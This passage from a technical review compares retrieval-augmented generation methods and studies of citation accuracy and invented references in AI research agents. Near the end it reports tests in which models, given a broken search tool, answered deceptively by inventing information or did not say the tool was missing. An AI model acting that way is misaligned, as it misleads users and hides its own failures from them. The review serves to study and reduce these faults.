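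A single search works even less well when the question does not name its real subject. One of their test questions asks why the founder of the fashion label Versus died. A search for those words may reveal that the founder was Gianni Versace, but his murder in Miami Beach is much easier to find with his name in the query.

Earlier systems searched again every few tokens or after every sentence, using the text just written as the query. But the next sentence may be about a person or event that this text doesn't mention.

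### FLARE, one sentence at a time

FLARE, the method that Jiang and colleagues proposed, has the model draft the next sentence and bases the query on that draft. It works as follows:

1. The system searches with the user's question, and the model writes the first sentence from the results.
2. The model drafts the next sentence without any documents.
3. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the draft stays.
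4. Otherwise, the system turns the draft into a query, leaving out any token with a probability below a lower threshold, β.
5. The model receives the documents that this query finds and writes the sentence again.
6. The system discards those documents and returns to step 2 until the answer is complete.

With θ at 0, FLARE never searches after the first sentence, and with θ at 1 it searches for almost every sentence. Jiang and colleagues mostly set θ to 0.8 and β to 0.4.

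Suppose a model writing a biography of Ilse Brandvik drafts the sentence "Brandvik published a field guide to alpine mosses in 1949." If each word counts as one token, the model gave "alpine" a probability of 0.7, "1949" a probability of 0.3, and every other word at least 0.8. FLARE searches because two words are below 0.8. It removes words below 0.4 from the query, here only "1949", which leaves "Brandvik published a field guide to alpine mosses in". The search finds the encyclopedia entry, and the model rewrites the sentence with the correct date, 1952.

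Leaving out the doubtful word stops it from misdirecting the search, since a query containing "1949" might favour pages about other books from that year. Another version of FLARE has a language model write a question that the doubtful words would answer, such as "When did Brandvik publish her field guide?" The two versions did about equally well.

The same example shows how FLARE can fail. FLARE would not have searched if the model had been confident of both "alpine" and "1949", and models can be confident of false claims. If the draft had started with "She", the query would not have contained Brandvik's name. FLARE also accepts the rewritten sentence without checking it, so it would not detect whether the model had ignored the documents.

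### Large gains on two-step questions, small ones on long answers

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with a version of GPT-3.5 on up to 500 questions from each of four sets. 2WikiMultihopQA has two-step questions like the one about Versus. StrategyQA asks yes/no questions that need common sense, such as whether a pear would sink in water. ASQA asks ambiguous questions whose answers should cover every meaning, and WikiAsp asks for summaries covering specified aspects of a subject. They scored the first three sets by exact match, meaning agreement with the expected answers, and WikiAsp by an automatic rating of factual consistency.

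| Test | No retrieval | One search | Search after every sentence | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.2 | 39.4 | 39.0 | 51.0 |
| StrategyQA | 72.9 | 68.6 | 71.0 | 77.3 |
| ASQA | 33.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| WikiAsp | 47.1 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 53.4 |

On the two-step questions, a single search provided about half of FLARE's total gain over no retrieval. On ASQA and WikiAsp, which are closer to ordinary long-form writing, a single search provided more than 80% of the gain. FLARE's remaining lead over a single search on ASQA is 1.3 points on 500 questions, which could be chance.

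Jiang and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks are harder to write for and to score. The questions may also matter. An ASQA question usually names its subject, so the first search can find much of what the answer needs, whereas the question about Versus leaves out the name needed for the second search.

FLARE brought no significant gain on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that call for in-depth explanations. A single search did not help either. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of scoring such answers, so it is unclear whether the retrieved documents were useless or helped in ways the scores didn't measure.

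Most of FLARE's advantage on two-step questions comes from its queries. When the system ran a search for every sentence, exact match was 39.0 with the previous sentence as the query and 48.8 with a draft of the next one. Leaving doubtful words out of the draft query raised exact match to 51.0.

Searching for only some sentences reduced the number of searches without lowering accuracy. On 2WikiMultihopQA, scores stopped rising once the system searched for more than 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, they fell once it searched for more than half, and a single search at the start was worse than none. Evidently, unnecessary documents can cause a model to get questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

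### Deciding when to search

Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, argue that a low probability is a poor reason to search if the word hardly matters. Their method gives each token the score

score = entropy × highest attention from any later token × s,

where s is 0 for common function words like "the" and 1 for all others. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens. The attention term measures how strongly later text draws on the token. If "1949" has an entropy of 1.5 and a highest attention of 0.5, it scores 0.75. If "alpine" has an entropy of 1 and a highest attention of 0.2, it scores 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, only the date triggers a search.

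DRAGIN then builds the query from the words that the model attended to most when it wrote the doubtful token, wherever they occur in the text, so the query can include "Ilse Brandvik" even if the current sentence calls her "she". The system cuts the text at the doubtful token and has the model continue from there with the new documents.

Su and colleagues compared the methods on four question sets, using three models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. DRAGIN beat a single search in 10 of the 12 comparisons, while their version of FLARE did worse than a single search in 11. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, for example, exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA was 24.5% with one search, 22.4% with FLARE and 30.4% with DRAGIN.

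One reason may be that FLARE sometimes rarely searched. With Vicuna on one set, it made an average of 0.34 searches per answer, so about two-thirds or more of the answers received no documents. But with Llama 2 13B on the same set, it made 5.5 searches per answer and still did worse than a single search. A threshold on raw probability seems to transfer poorly from one model to another.

DRAGIN's answers in these tests were only a few sentences long, so its success is little evidence of how well it works on long texts. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that DRAGIN can search only after the model's uncertainty has appeared. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis of 35 methods, in which simple measures of uncertainty often matched or beat complex ones.

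*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a model to decide when to search. The model writes special marks alongside its text. It uses one to request a search and others to judge whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence, and how useful the answer is. To create the training data, GPT-4 labelled several thousand examples for each kind of mark, a smaller critic model learned from those labels, and the critic then added marks to 150,000 examples.

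When Self-RAG searches, it writes one candidate sentence for each passage it retrieves. It ranks the candidates by their probability plus a weighted sum of the ratings. Developers can change the weight for support without retraining the model. Raising it made citations more accurate but the text less fluent.

Here too, the first search brought most of the gain. On biographies, Llama 2 7B had a FActScore of 44.5% without retrieval and 78.0% with one search. A version fine-tuned on the same questions and answers as Self-RAG reached 78.2% with one search, and Self-RAG reached 81.2%. On ASQA, Self-RAG's exact match was 30.0%, slightly below the other fine-tuned version's 31.0%.

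The large difference was in citation precision, the share of citations that supported the text, which was 66.9% for Self-RAG and 5.0% for the fine-tuned version. But the fine-tuned version had seen no retrieved passages during training, so the comparison mostly shows that a model has to learn to cite.

### Ewe's working memory

FLARE, DRAGIN and Self-RAG all rely on the writing model's own uncertainty or its ratings of its own sentences. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Ewe, which adds a separate fact-checker and changes how the model reads retrieved text.

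When a language model reads a token, it stores two sets of numbers for it, called keys and values, which later tokens consult through attention. Ewe computes the keys and values for each retrieved text separately and keeps them in k memory units. For every new token, the model reads its own text together with each unit in parallel, and once more without any unit. Each layer of the network then combines the results:

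h = (α₁h₁ + … + αₖ₊₁hₖ₊₁) / (α₁ + … + αₖ₊₁)

Here hᵢ is the result of one reading, and αᵢ reflects how strongly the model's attention responded in that reading. Suppose there are two memory units with α's of 5 and 3, and the model's text alone has an α of 2. The three readings then contribute 50%, 30% and 20%.

Because the units are separate, Ewe can replace one without reprocessing the others or the text written so far. New material replaces the oldest unit.

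Writing with Ewe goes through these steps:

1. Ewe retrieves passages for the user's question and fills the memory.
2. The model writes, and at frequent pauses Ewe searches Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages with the question and the latest sentence. Sufficiently relevant passages enter the memory.
3. At less frequent pauses, the fact-checker splits the latest sentence into claims, searches Google for each one and judges whether the results support it.
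4. If a claim fails, the evidence enters the memory, and Ewe deletes the sentence and has the model write it again.

Suppose the model writes that the bird of paradise plant prefers dry air. The checker finds that the plant thrives at 60% to 70% humidity, so Ewe backtracks to the end of the previous sentence and the model continues with that evidence in its memory. In the main tests, Ewe searched at every step and ran the fact-checker at every eighth step. It skipped a pause if the model had not finished a new sentence.

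Chen and colleagues tested Ewe on four sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. The table shows VeriScore's F1, which combines precision and recall, for Llama 3.1 70B. Chain-of-verification, in which the model generates questions to check its own draft, also had access to retrieved passages in these tests.

| Method | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
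| One search | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| DRAGIN | 71.5 | 57.2 | 65.3 | 42.8 |
| Chain-of-verification with retrieval | 67.4 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 |
| Ewe | 75.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 49.7 |

Chen and colleagues summarise the gain as 2 to 6 points. Compared with searching once, the four gains are 3.2, 4.2, 0.9 and 5.9 points. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the gains are only 0.8 to 1.6 points, perhaps because a weaker model uses the feedback less well.

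DRAGIN had clearly beaten a single search on short, multi-step answers, but it did no better than a single search on these long ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that the way it forms queries does not suit long texts.

Ewe's extra searching and checking did not make the answers less helpful. As judge, GPT-4o chose Ewe's answers over the plain 70B model's about half the time, but chose answers written after a single search only 37% to 49% of the time.

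A higher F1 doesn't always mean fewer false claims, since F1 also rises when an answer contains more supported claims. On 50 LongFact prompts, the version of Ewe with the best F1 had a precision of 72.1% and a recall of 79.4%. Searching only once gave 70.7% and 75.6%. Most of the improvement was in recall, and more than a quarter of the claims still lacked support. Other ways of passing on the checker's feedback raised precision to 77% or 78%, but recall fell to about 73%.

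### When the checker also keeps the score

Ewe's fact-checker is adapted from VeriScore, the metric used to score Ewe's answers. Ewe is therefore more likely to remove sentences that VeriScore would mark down, and likely to keep false claims that VeriScore would miss.

This overlap can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose 20 of an answer's 100 claims are false and the checker misses ten of the false ones. The answer's measured precision is 90%, but its true precision is 80%. If the system rewrites the ten rejected claims until they pass, measured precision rises to 100%. But if four of the rewritten claims are still false, true precision rises only to 86%.

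One of Ewe's ablations suggests that part of the gain comes from this kind of selection. Chen and colleagues removed all of the checker's written feedback, so Ewe only discarded and rewrote the sentences that failed. Its VeriScore was still slightly better than with one search.

Ewe worked better when it gave the model passages as feedback than when it gave instructions. When instructed to avoid particular false claims, the model sometimes repeated one and noted that it might be inaccurate.

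Chen and colleagues also had six people judge sentences from Ewe and from the system that searched once. They excluded the 25 of 120 judgments that were "unable to decide". Agreement between people and VeriScore, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), was 0.65 for Ewe's sentences and 0.61 for the other system's. The metric therefore seems to work about as well on text that its own checker has filtered as on other text.

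That is some reassurance about the overlap, but it does not establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the check made Ewe's text more factual. They did not report how many sentences from each system people judged to be true. Their sample could not show this reliably either, because they chose it to include equal numbers of sentences for each count of suspected errors. A fairer test would have people, or a scorer built on other models and sources, check complete answers from both systems.

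When the memory held many units, old passages stayed in it after the text had moved on, and precision fell. Shorter units raised precision and lowered recall, while longer ones did the opposite. Searching both Wikipedia and the web collection produced the best results on LongFact and Biography, but searching only one of them worked better on the other two datasets.

### Keeping a fact next to the words that use it

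Retrieving the right document does not ensure that the model uses it. In an earlier experiment, GPT-3.5 answered less accurately when the document with the answer was in the middle of a long input. *Micro-Macro Retrieval* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by bringing each important fact closer to where the model uses it.

Their model first reasons and searches outside sources, a step they call macro retrieval. When it finds a fact the answer needs, it saves it under a short name, as in "guide year: 1952". While writing the answer, it looks up the saved entry just before the words that depend on it, which is micro retrieval. The date then appears immediately before the sentence about the field guide, instead of thousands of tokens earlier.

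Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models, first to search for facts and save them, then to look up what they had saved. The reward depended mainly on the final answer, and less on whether the model saved the right facts and used them. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 38.7% on one set of questions after training in stages, compared with 13.2% when it had to learn everything at once.

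The gains over ReSearch, a similarly trained system that searches only while reasoning, were small. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several steps, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.1% on exact match, compared with 22.3% for ReSearch at the same size. It scored 23.4% when it received all its saved facts together at the start of the answer. Looking up each fact just before using it added only 0.7 points, or about 18 of the 2,417 questions, which could be chance.

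The method helped more when the model had to answer several questions at once. With three MuSiQue questions in one prompt, it scored 17.9%, compared with 14.2% for ReSearch. This fits the idea that proximity matters more as the input grows.

These tests scored short answers, although the paper emphasizes long-form hallucination. The models wrote only about 400 to 500 tokens per question, most of them presumably reasoning. A report would need many more saved facts, and the model selects what to save. If it misreads a source and saves "1949", micro retrieval will put the wrong year next to the sentence about the field guide.

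### Checking one section at a time

*RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) applies planning, retrieval and checking to whole documents. Singh designed it for organisations that must run small models on their own computers because they cannot send confidential reports to an outside company.

The system first writes an outline from summaries of the source documents, with search terms for each section. It then writes one section at a time from five retrieved passages, a short summary of the previous section and a running summary of the whole text. After each section, a checker extracts the claims and compares each one with passages from the source documents. The section passes if

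supported claims / all claims ≥ 0.8.

If the section fails, the system searches again using the failed claims as queries and rewrites only the sentences that contain them, for up to three rounds. A section with 20 claims can pass with four unsupported. Singh found that a stricter threshold of 0.9 could cause needless revisions of legal texts, because the checker rejected valid claims whose wording differed from the sources.

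The table compares RH-RAG with a system that also searches at two levels of detail but writes in one pass. Each cell gives SummaC and then AlignScore, two automatic measures of how well a text agrees with its sources.

| System | Literary | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass with two-level retrieval | 46.3 / 71.3 | 43.2 / 73.1 | 44.7 / 72.6 |
| RH-RAG without the checker | 41.7 / 73.3 | 42.8 / 74.2 | 41.4 / 73.7 |
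| RH-RAG | 47.6 / 76.7 | 48.7 / 78.5 | 47.5 / 78.3 |

Without the checker, RH-RAG scored lower than the one-pass system on SummaC in all three fields, though slightly higher on AlignScore. Planning and writing in sections therefore did not reliably improve factual accuracy, while adding the checker raised both scores. The checker and SummaC both test whether a source implies a statement, so part of the SummaC gain may again reflect this shared method. The AlignScore gain is more independent evidence because AlignScore uses a different model.

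A stronger model could do about as well without these steps. GPT-4o, writing directly from retrieved passages, scored 49.1 and 79.1 on the literary texts and was roughly level with RH-RAG in the other two fields.

RH-RAG's sample document also shows that a factual check can leave repetition in place. The document is a guide to financial independence based on a popular book. It contains the sentence "Prioritizing your own financial needs is crucial for effective cash flow management" at least four times across two sections, and most of its sections repeat the same advice about choosing the right people and taking time for oneself.

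The running summary may have caused some of this. One passage recommends having "a long memory of the document's comprehensive guide", which looks like wording from the system's memory that the model copied into the text by mistake. The instructions prohibited repeating earlier sections, but the check did not enforce this. A repeated sentence that agrees with the source even helps a section pass, because it adds to the number of supported claims.

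### The cost in searches, model calls and time

Jiang and colleagues report that FLARE ran a search for 30% to 60% of sentences, depending on the task. The model writes each of those sentences twice, once before the search and once after. If FLARE ran a search for half of the sentences in a 200-sentence report, it would run 100 searches and write 300 sentences.

Rereading can take more computation than the extra writing. FLARE puts new documents at the start of the input, so in a simple implementation the model has to process all its earlier text again. If the 200 sentences have 20 words each, the model rereads an average of 2,000 words for each of the 100 rewrites, or 200,000 in total. For a report twice as long, the total would be four times as large.

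Ewe avoids this rereading by replacing single memory units, but its fact-checker must run a search for every claim it checks. Chen and colleagues state that Ewe is not significantly slower than FLARE or DRAGIN, but they give no timings.

Micro-Macro Retrieval gives the clearest figures for model calls and running time. With a 3-billion-parameter model on four A100 processors, a question took an average of 4.8 to 7.6 model calls and 4.6 to 6.8 seconds, depending on the question set. It took less than 10% longer than ReSearch, because looking up a saved fact is much quicker than running a new search. The time rose from 6.8 seconds for one question to 22.3 seconds for three in the same prompt.

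By a rough estimate from its design, RH-RAG needs about four calls to a language model to write a section, extract its claims and update the two summaries, and about two more for each round of revision. A ten-section document would then need 40 to 100 calls, plus those for the outline. A separate, smaller model would also have to compare every claim with its passages.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that combine retrieval with agents, estimates that checking a drafted answer through retrieval roughly doubles the time it takes to produce the answer. The check cannot correct a claim if no document in the collection contains the right answer.

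Developers can run fewer fact-checks by checking only the sentences a model generates with low confidence. When Chen and colleagues did this with Ewe, a well-chosen confidence threshold produced better VeriScore results than checking at fixed intervals, with fewer checks. However, this method would miss errors generated with high confidence, because those sentences would skip the fact-checker, the only component that looks for outside evidence against them.

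## Do retrieved sources control what the model writes?

A model can write from memory even when the right document is in its input, or cite a page that does not support its sentence. An ordinary quality score may not reveal either fault. Researchers found this in 2021 when they tested a leading system for answering open-ended questions.

### A top-ranked system that ignored its documents

ELI5, the question set on which FLARE later brought no significant gain, comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) presents a system that topped the public ELI5 leaderboard. For each question, a retriever picked seven passages from Wikipedia, and a language model with 486 million parameters wrote an answer of about 190 words from the question and the passages.

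They then kept the trained model but replaced the seven passages with random ones from Wikipedia. The automatic score hardly changed, at 24.42 with the retrieved passages and 24.20 with the random ones, although a model that relied on its sources should have done much worse. People who compared the two kinds of answer preferred the one based on retrieved passages in 40% of cases (78 votes) and the one based on random passages in 33% (64 votes), and called the rest ties. That difference is too small to show a real preference. With a higher p in nucleus sampling, people preferred the answers based on random passages slightly more often, by 37% to 31%.

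The retrieved passages also had little effect on the wording of the answers. When the model was given these passages, 34.4% of the nouns, names and numbers in its answers appeared in them but not in the question. When it was given random passages instead, the same measure was 31.7%, even though the model had not seen the retrieved passages.

The leaderboard scores could not show whether a model used the passages it was given. An answer earned credit only if the system's top-ranked passage came from a page that human annotators had chosen, so a model paired with a good retriever could earn credit even if it ignored that passage.

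### Familiar questions and a misleading score

Krishna and colleagues suggest two reasons why the model ignored its passages. The first is that it had already seen versions of most of the questions. Of 300 questions held back from training, 81% had a paraphrase in the training set, and the rest had a question there on a similar topic. The second is that the human answers, which came from Reddit, shared little wording with the Wikipedia passages, so the passages did little to help the model predict the answers during training.

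The automatic score, ROUGE-L, did not show the problem. It measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Suppose the reference answer is "Brandvik published a field guide in 1952". The false answer "Brandvik published a field guide in 1949" shares six of the reference's seven words and scores 86%, while the true answer "Her moss handbook came out in 1952" shares only two and scores 29%.

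Repetition also raised ROUGE-L scores on ELI5. Copying the question five times, without answering it, scored 20.0, while two earlier systems with retrieval scored 16.1 and 18.5. Krishna and colleagues' system scored 24.4, compared with 21.2 for the longest human answer to each question. Yet people preferred the human answer in 68% of comparisons and the system's in 14%.

This model was very small by current standards and had been trained only on old books before ELI5, so the result is not evidence that current models ignore their sources. The test is still useful because anyone can replace a system's documents and see whether its answers change.

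### Working links, unsupported claims

Research agents now attach citations to individual sentences, so evaluators can compare each claim with the page it cites. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across search engines and research agents.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports. For each citation, a program tested whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page covered the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim's facts. The table gives seven of the results.

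| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who finds that a linked page is relevant has therefore learned little about whether it supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse than their predecessors.

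These figures probably understate how well the models cite. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the citation was not meant to support. The judge also marked uncertain cases as failures. These rules applied to all the models, so they explain the low scores better than the differences between models.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have to combine many of them. A report based on two calls may also make simpler claims, which are easier to support.

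A high citation count can hide inaccurate citations. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than any other system tested, but its citations were less accurate than those of Perplexity's research agent.

### Bad citations and invented claims

A citation can be wrong even when the claim is true and the model has found evidence for it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, distinguished poor citation from invention in the three open-source research agents that led a public ranking in May 2026. In these agents, some models search and take notes, and another, the orchestrator, assembles the report.

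The researchers first measured what share of the sentences that needed a source had citations that supported them (citation recall). They then traced each sentence that failed this test back through the notes to the step where the mistake occurred. They called the mistake a hallucination if the material available at that step did not support the sentence. Otherwise, the model had support for the sentence but cited it badly, for example by leaving out a citation.

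| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations among the traced errors | Implied share of sentences hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

The last column is the share of failed sentences multiplied by the share of hallucinations. This is a rough estimate, because the errors the team could not trace may have been of different kinds from those it could. Each system wrote only 20 reports. In a separate check, the automatic judge agreed with human labels on 76% of the sentences.

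MS-Agent may invent slightly less than AI-Q, although citation recall alone would suggest that it is much less truthful. One problem with its reports is that they sometimes cite internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, often invented precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality.

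Mistakes were rare when a model condensed one document at a time. Of the excerpts that AI-Q copied from single pages, 3.8% had lost necessary context, but 70.8% of the sentences in its research notes, which combine several pages, contained a mistake. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the excerpts instead of the notes. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that supported their sentence rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Simply telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the two figures to 69.6% and 91.0%. The standard errors on recall were three to four points, so the size of the recall gain is uncertain.

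Revising a report can undo such gains. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that OpenAI's research agent lost an average of seven supported claims and 11 citations when it revised a report.

### References that do not exist

A model without search can invent the reference itself. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. This fits the view that models invent more on topics where their knowledge is limited.

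Invented references are rarer in systems that search, but they still occur. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested over 53,000 links from ten systems released by 2025. They counted a link as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy. By this test, 3% to 13% of the links were invented, although this could include dead links to real pages that the archive had missed.

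The two research agents invented 10.7% of their links on average, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. The agents' higher average is due almost entirely to Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which invented 13.3% of its links and produced nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's research agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than the average for models with ordinary search.

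Some models can fix most of their dead links if they have a tool for testing them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models such a tool and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that it had flagged.

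A real reference can still be irrelevant. *BizSage* (2026), which presents a research agent, checked the references in 20 literature surveys from each of several systems. It found no invented references among its own agent's 894, five in one rival's surveys and two in another's. But about 40% of one rival's real references came from unrelated fields.

### Four failures and their remedies

Suppose a user asks about Ilse Brandvik's field guide, which appeared in 1952. A system with retrieval can go wrong in four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

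| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful retrieved | The search finds only other botanists, and the model writes "1949" from memory | Search again with a better query, or admit that no source was found |
| Source wrong | A bookseller's page gives 1925, and the model repeats it | Compare independent sources |
| Source ignored | The encyclopedia entry gives 1952, but the model writes "1949" | Train the model to follow its sources |
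| Source stretched | The entry gives only the date, but the model adds that the guide was the first of its kind | Check every detail against the source and remove what it does not support |

OpenAI tests the first failure by asking questions that require a search while the search tool is broken. Its older model o3 answered deceptively, for example by inventing information, 61% of the time. The rate was 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded during training for admitting that it could not complete such tasks, and 9.1% for GPT-5.2. In a similar test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to not mention that the search tool was missing. These tests may overstate how well models handle the more common case, in which the search works but returns plausible, useless pages, because a broken tool is easier to notice.

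Checking an answer against its source will not reveal an error copied from that source. The faulty source can also be another model's notes. Hirsch and colleagues traced one case in which a search model invented a claim, and the models that wrote the notes and the report repeated it faithfully. Giving the orchestrator excerpts from the original page would prevent this, but would not correct an error on the page itself.

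TrajectoryKit's invented statistics are examples of stretching. The source may well discuss the subject, so a relevance check would pass them, and only checking the number against the source would catch the mistake. The claim-by-claim checks in Ewe and RH-RAG are the right kind of remedy.

Tests of whether a model uses its sources often include false passages, such as one that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A model that answers "Rome" passes, because it must have taken the answer from the passage and not from memory. On ConFiQA, a set of such questions, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer only 36% of the time. Ignoring the passage is a failure if the user has supplied newer information than the model learned in training, but an advantage if the passage is wrong.

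### GenDiE: training one sentence at a time

A long answer can contain five sentences that follow the sources and one that does not. Training on the whole answer as a good example also teaches the model to write the bad sentence. *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents GenDiE, a training method that compares individual sentences instead.

Each comparison uses two possible next sentences for the same text. Training makes the model more likely to write the better sentence and teaches it to give that sentence a higher faithfulness score. For instance, after "Ilse Brandvik was a Norwegian botanist", "She published a field guide in 1952" should score higher than "She taught in Bergen", because only the first is in the encyclopedia entry.

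The training has three rounds:

1. In the first round, the better sentences come from human answers. The model writes the worse ones without seeing the source passages.
2. In the second and third rounds, the model writes several candidates for each sentence, and then several continuations of each candidate. The result is a tree in which every complete branch is an answer.
3. A program picks the branch that contains the most expected answers. It pairs each sentence on that branch with an alternative to which the model gave a lower faithfulness score, and the model trains on these pairs.

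GenDiE can also use these scores when it answers a question. It writes three candidates for the next sentence of each partial answer, keeps the three highest-scoring partial answers overall, and repeats this for up to six sentences.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ASQA, one of the question sets used to test FLARE. They also tested it on ConFiQA, which it had not seen in training. The table reports faithfulness as AlignScore, the measure of agreement with sources that Singh used for RH-RAG.

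| Method | ASQA faithfulness | ASQA expected answers found | ConFiQA faithfulness | ConFiQA passage's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 75.1 | 47.2% | 44.6 | 36.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, greedy | 65.3 | 41.9% | 44.9 | 34.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, beam search | 73.9 | 44.6% | 66.0 | 59.7% |
| Whole-answer version of GenDiE, greedy | 64.5 | 43.1% | 69.8 | 77.9% |
| GenDiE, greedy | 73.9 | 43.6% | 72.3 | 73.7% |
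| GenDiE, beam search | 82.3 | 43.7% | 78.5 | 81.0% |
| GenDiE, sentence-level search | 84.9 | 45.8% | 80.7 | 84.6% |

On ASQA, the full method raises faithfulness by 19.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning with greedy decoding. Training accounts for 8.6 points, ordinary beam search for 8.4, and choosing among whole sentences for 2.6. Since beam search improved the ordinary fine-tuned model's faithfulness by about as much, the fairest estimate of the gain from training is eight to nine points.

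Training on sentences produced more faithful answers on ASQA than training on whole answers, scoring 73.9 compared with 64.5. On ConFiQA, however, the model trained on whole answers gave the passage's answer more often. The evidence for training on sentences is good for longer answers and mixed for questions whose answer is a single name.

Greater faithfulness to the retrieved passages brought only a small gain in correct answers. On ASQA, GenDiE's responses included 45.8% of the expected answers, compared with 44.6% for ordinary fine-tuning with beam search. GPT-4o's responses were less faithful but included 47.2%, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to what the model learned in training.

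GenDiE's training reduces one kind of error but increases another, because the model also follows sources that are wrong. It repeated the planted answer in 84.6% of ConFiQA questions, more than twice as often as GPT-4o. This training suits a company that answers questions from checked documents better than an agent that searches the open web, unless the agent also compares its sources. The tested answers were at most six sentences long, so they give little indication of how well the method would work on a report of several thousand words.

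### How much search reduces false claims

OpenAI measured factual errors in long answers with and without search when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The results are in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. One LongFact question set asks about broad concepts, and the other asks about specific objects, such as people or places. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong.

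| Prompts | o3, no search | o3, search | gpt-5-thinking, no search | gpt-5-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search removed about three-quarters of both models' errors in biographies, but only 24% to 43% of their errors in answers to the LongFact prompts. Biographies contain many dates, places and appointments that a model may recall poorly but can find on a web page.

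The choice of model mattered even more than search. Without search, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors on all three sets than o3 did with search. If errors are independent, search would still cut the share of gpt-5-thinking's 50-claim biographies that contain at least one error from 85% to about 40%.

OpenAI used o3 with web access as the grader, so it could accept a false claim that appears on a web page. This would favour the answers written with search, because the model and the grader could rely on the same faulty page.

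Newer models have no equally clear comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its card for GPT-6 Astra report tests on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, but they don't give separate results with search on and off. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on these conversations, though OpenAI warns that error rates on these difficult cases do not represent normal use.

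OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong in five subject areas when the model used search. But in tests by Onweller and colleagues, the pages it cited did not support about 41% of its claims. The two studies used different prompts and graders, but both figures could be accurate, because a model can state a true fact and cite a page that does not contain it.

Search therefore helps most with questions about specific, recorded facts that the model does not know well, and with questions where one fact is needed to find the next. It helps less with explanations of familiar concepts, where the model already makes few errors. Source errors and failed searches matter most for questions about very recent events or private documents, because the model cannot know the answer without a source.

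## Training a model to write only what it knows

When a model neither knows a fact nor finds a source for it, it does best to say that it doesn't know. In tests by Ivgi and colleagues, asking models to write only facts they were certain of mostly failed, so other researchers try to train models to leave out doubtful claims. The main objection to the results of this training is that a model can raise its factual precision just by writing less.

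### Why models learn to guess

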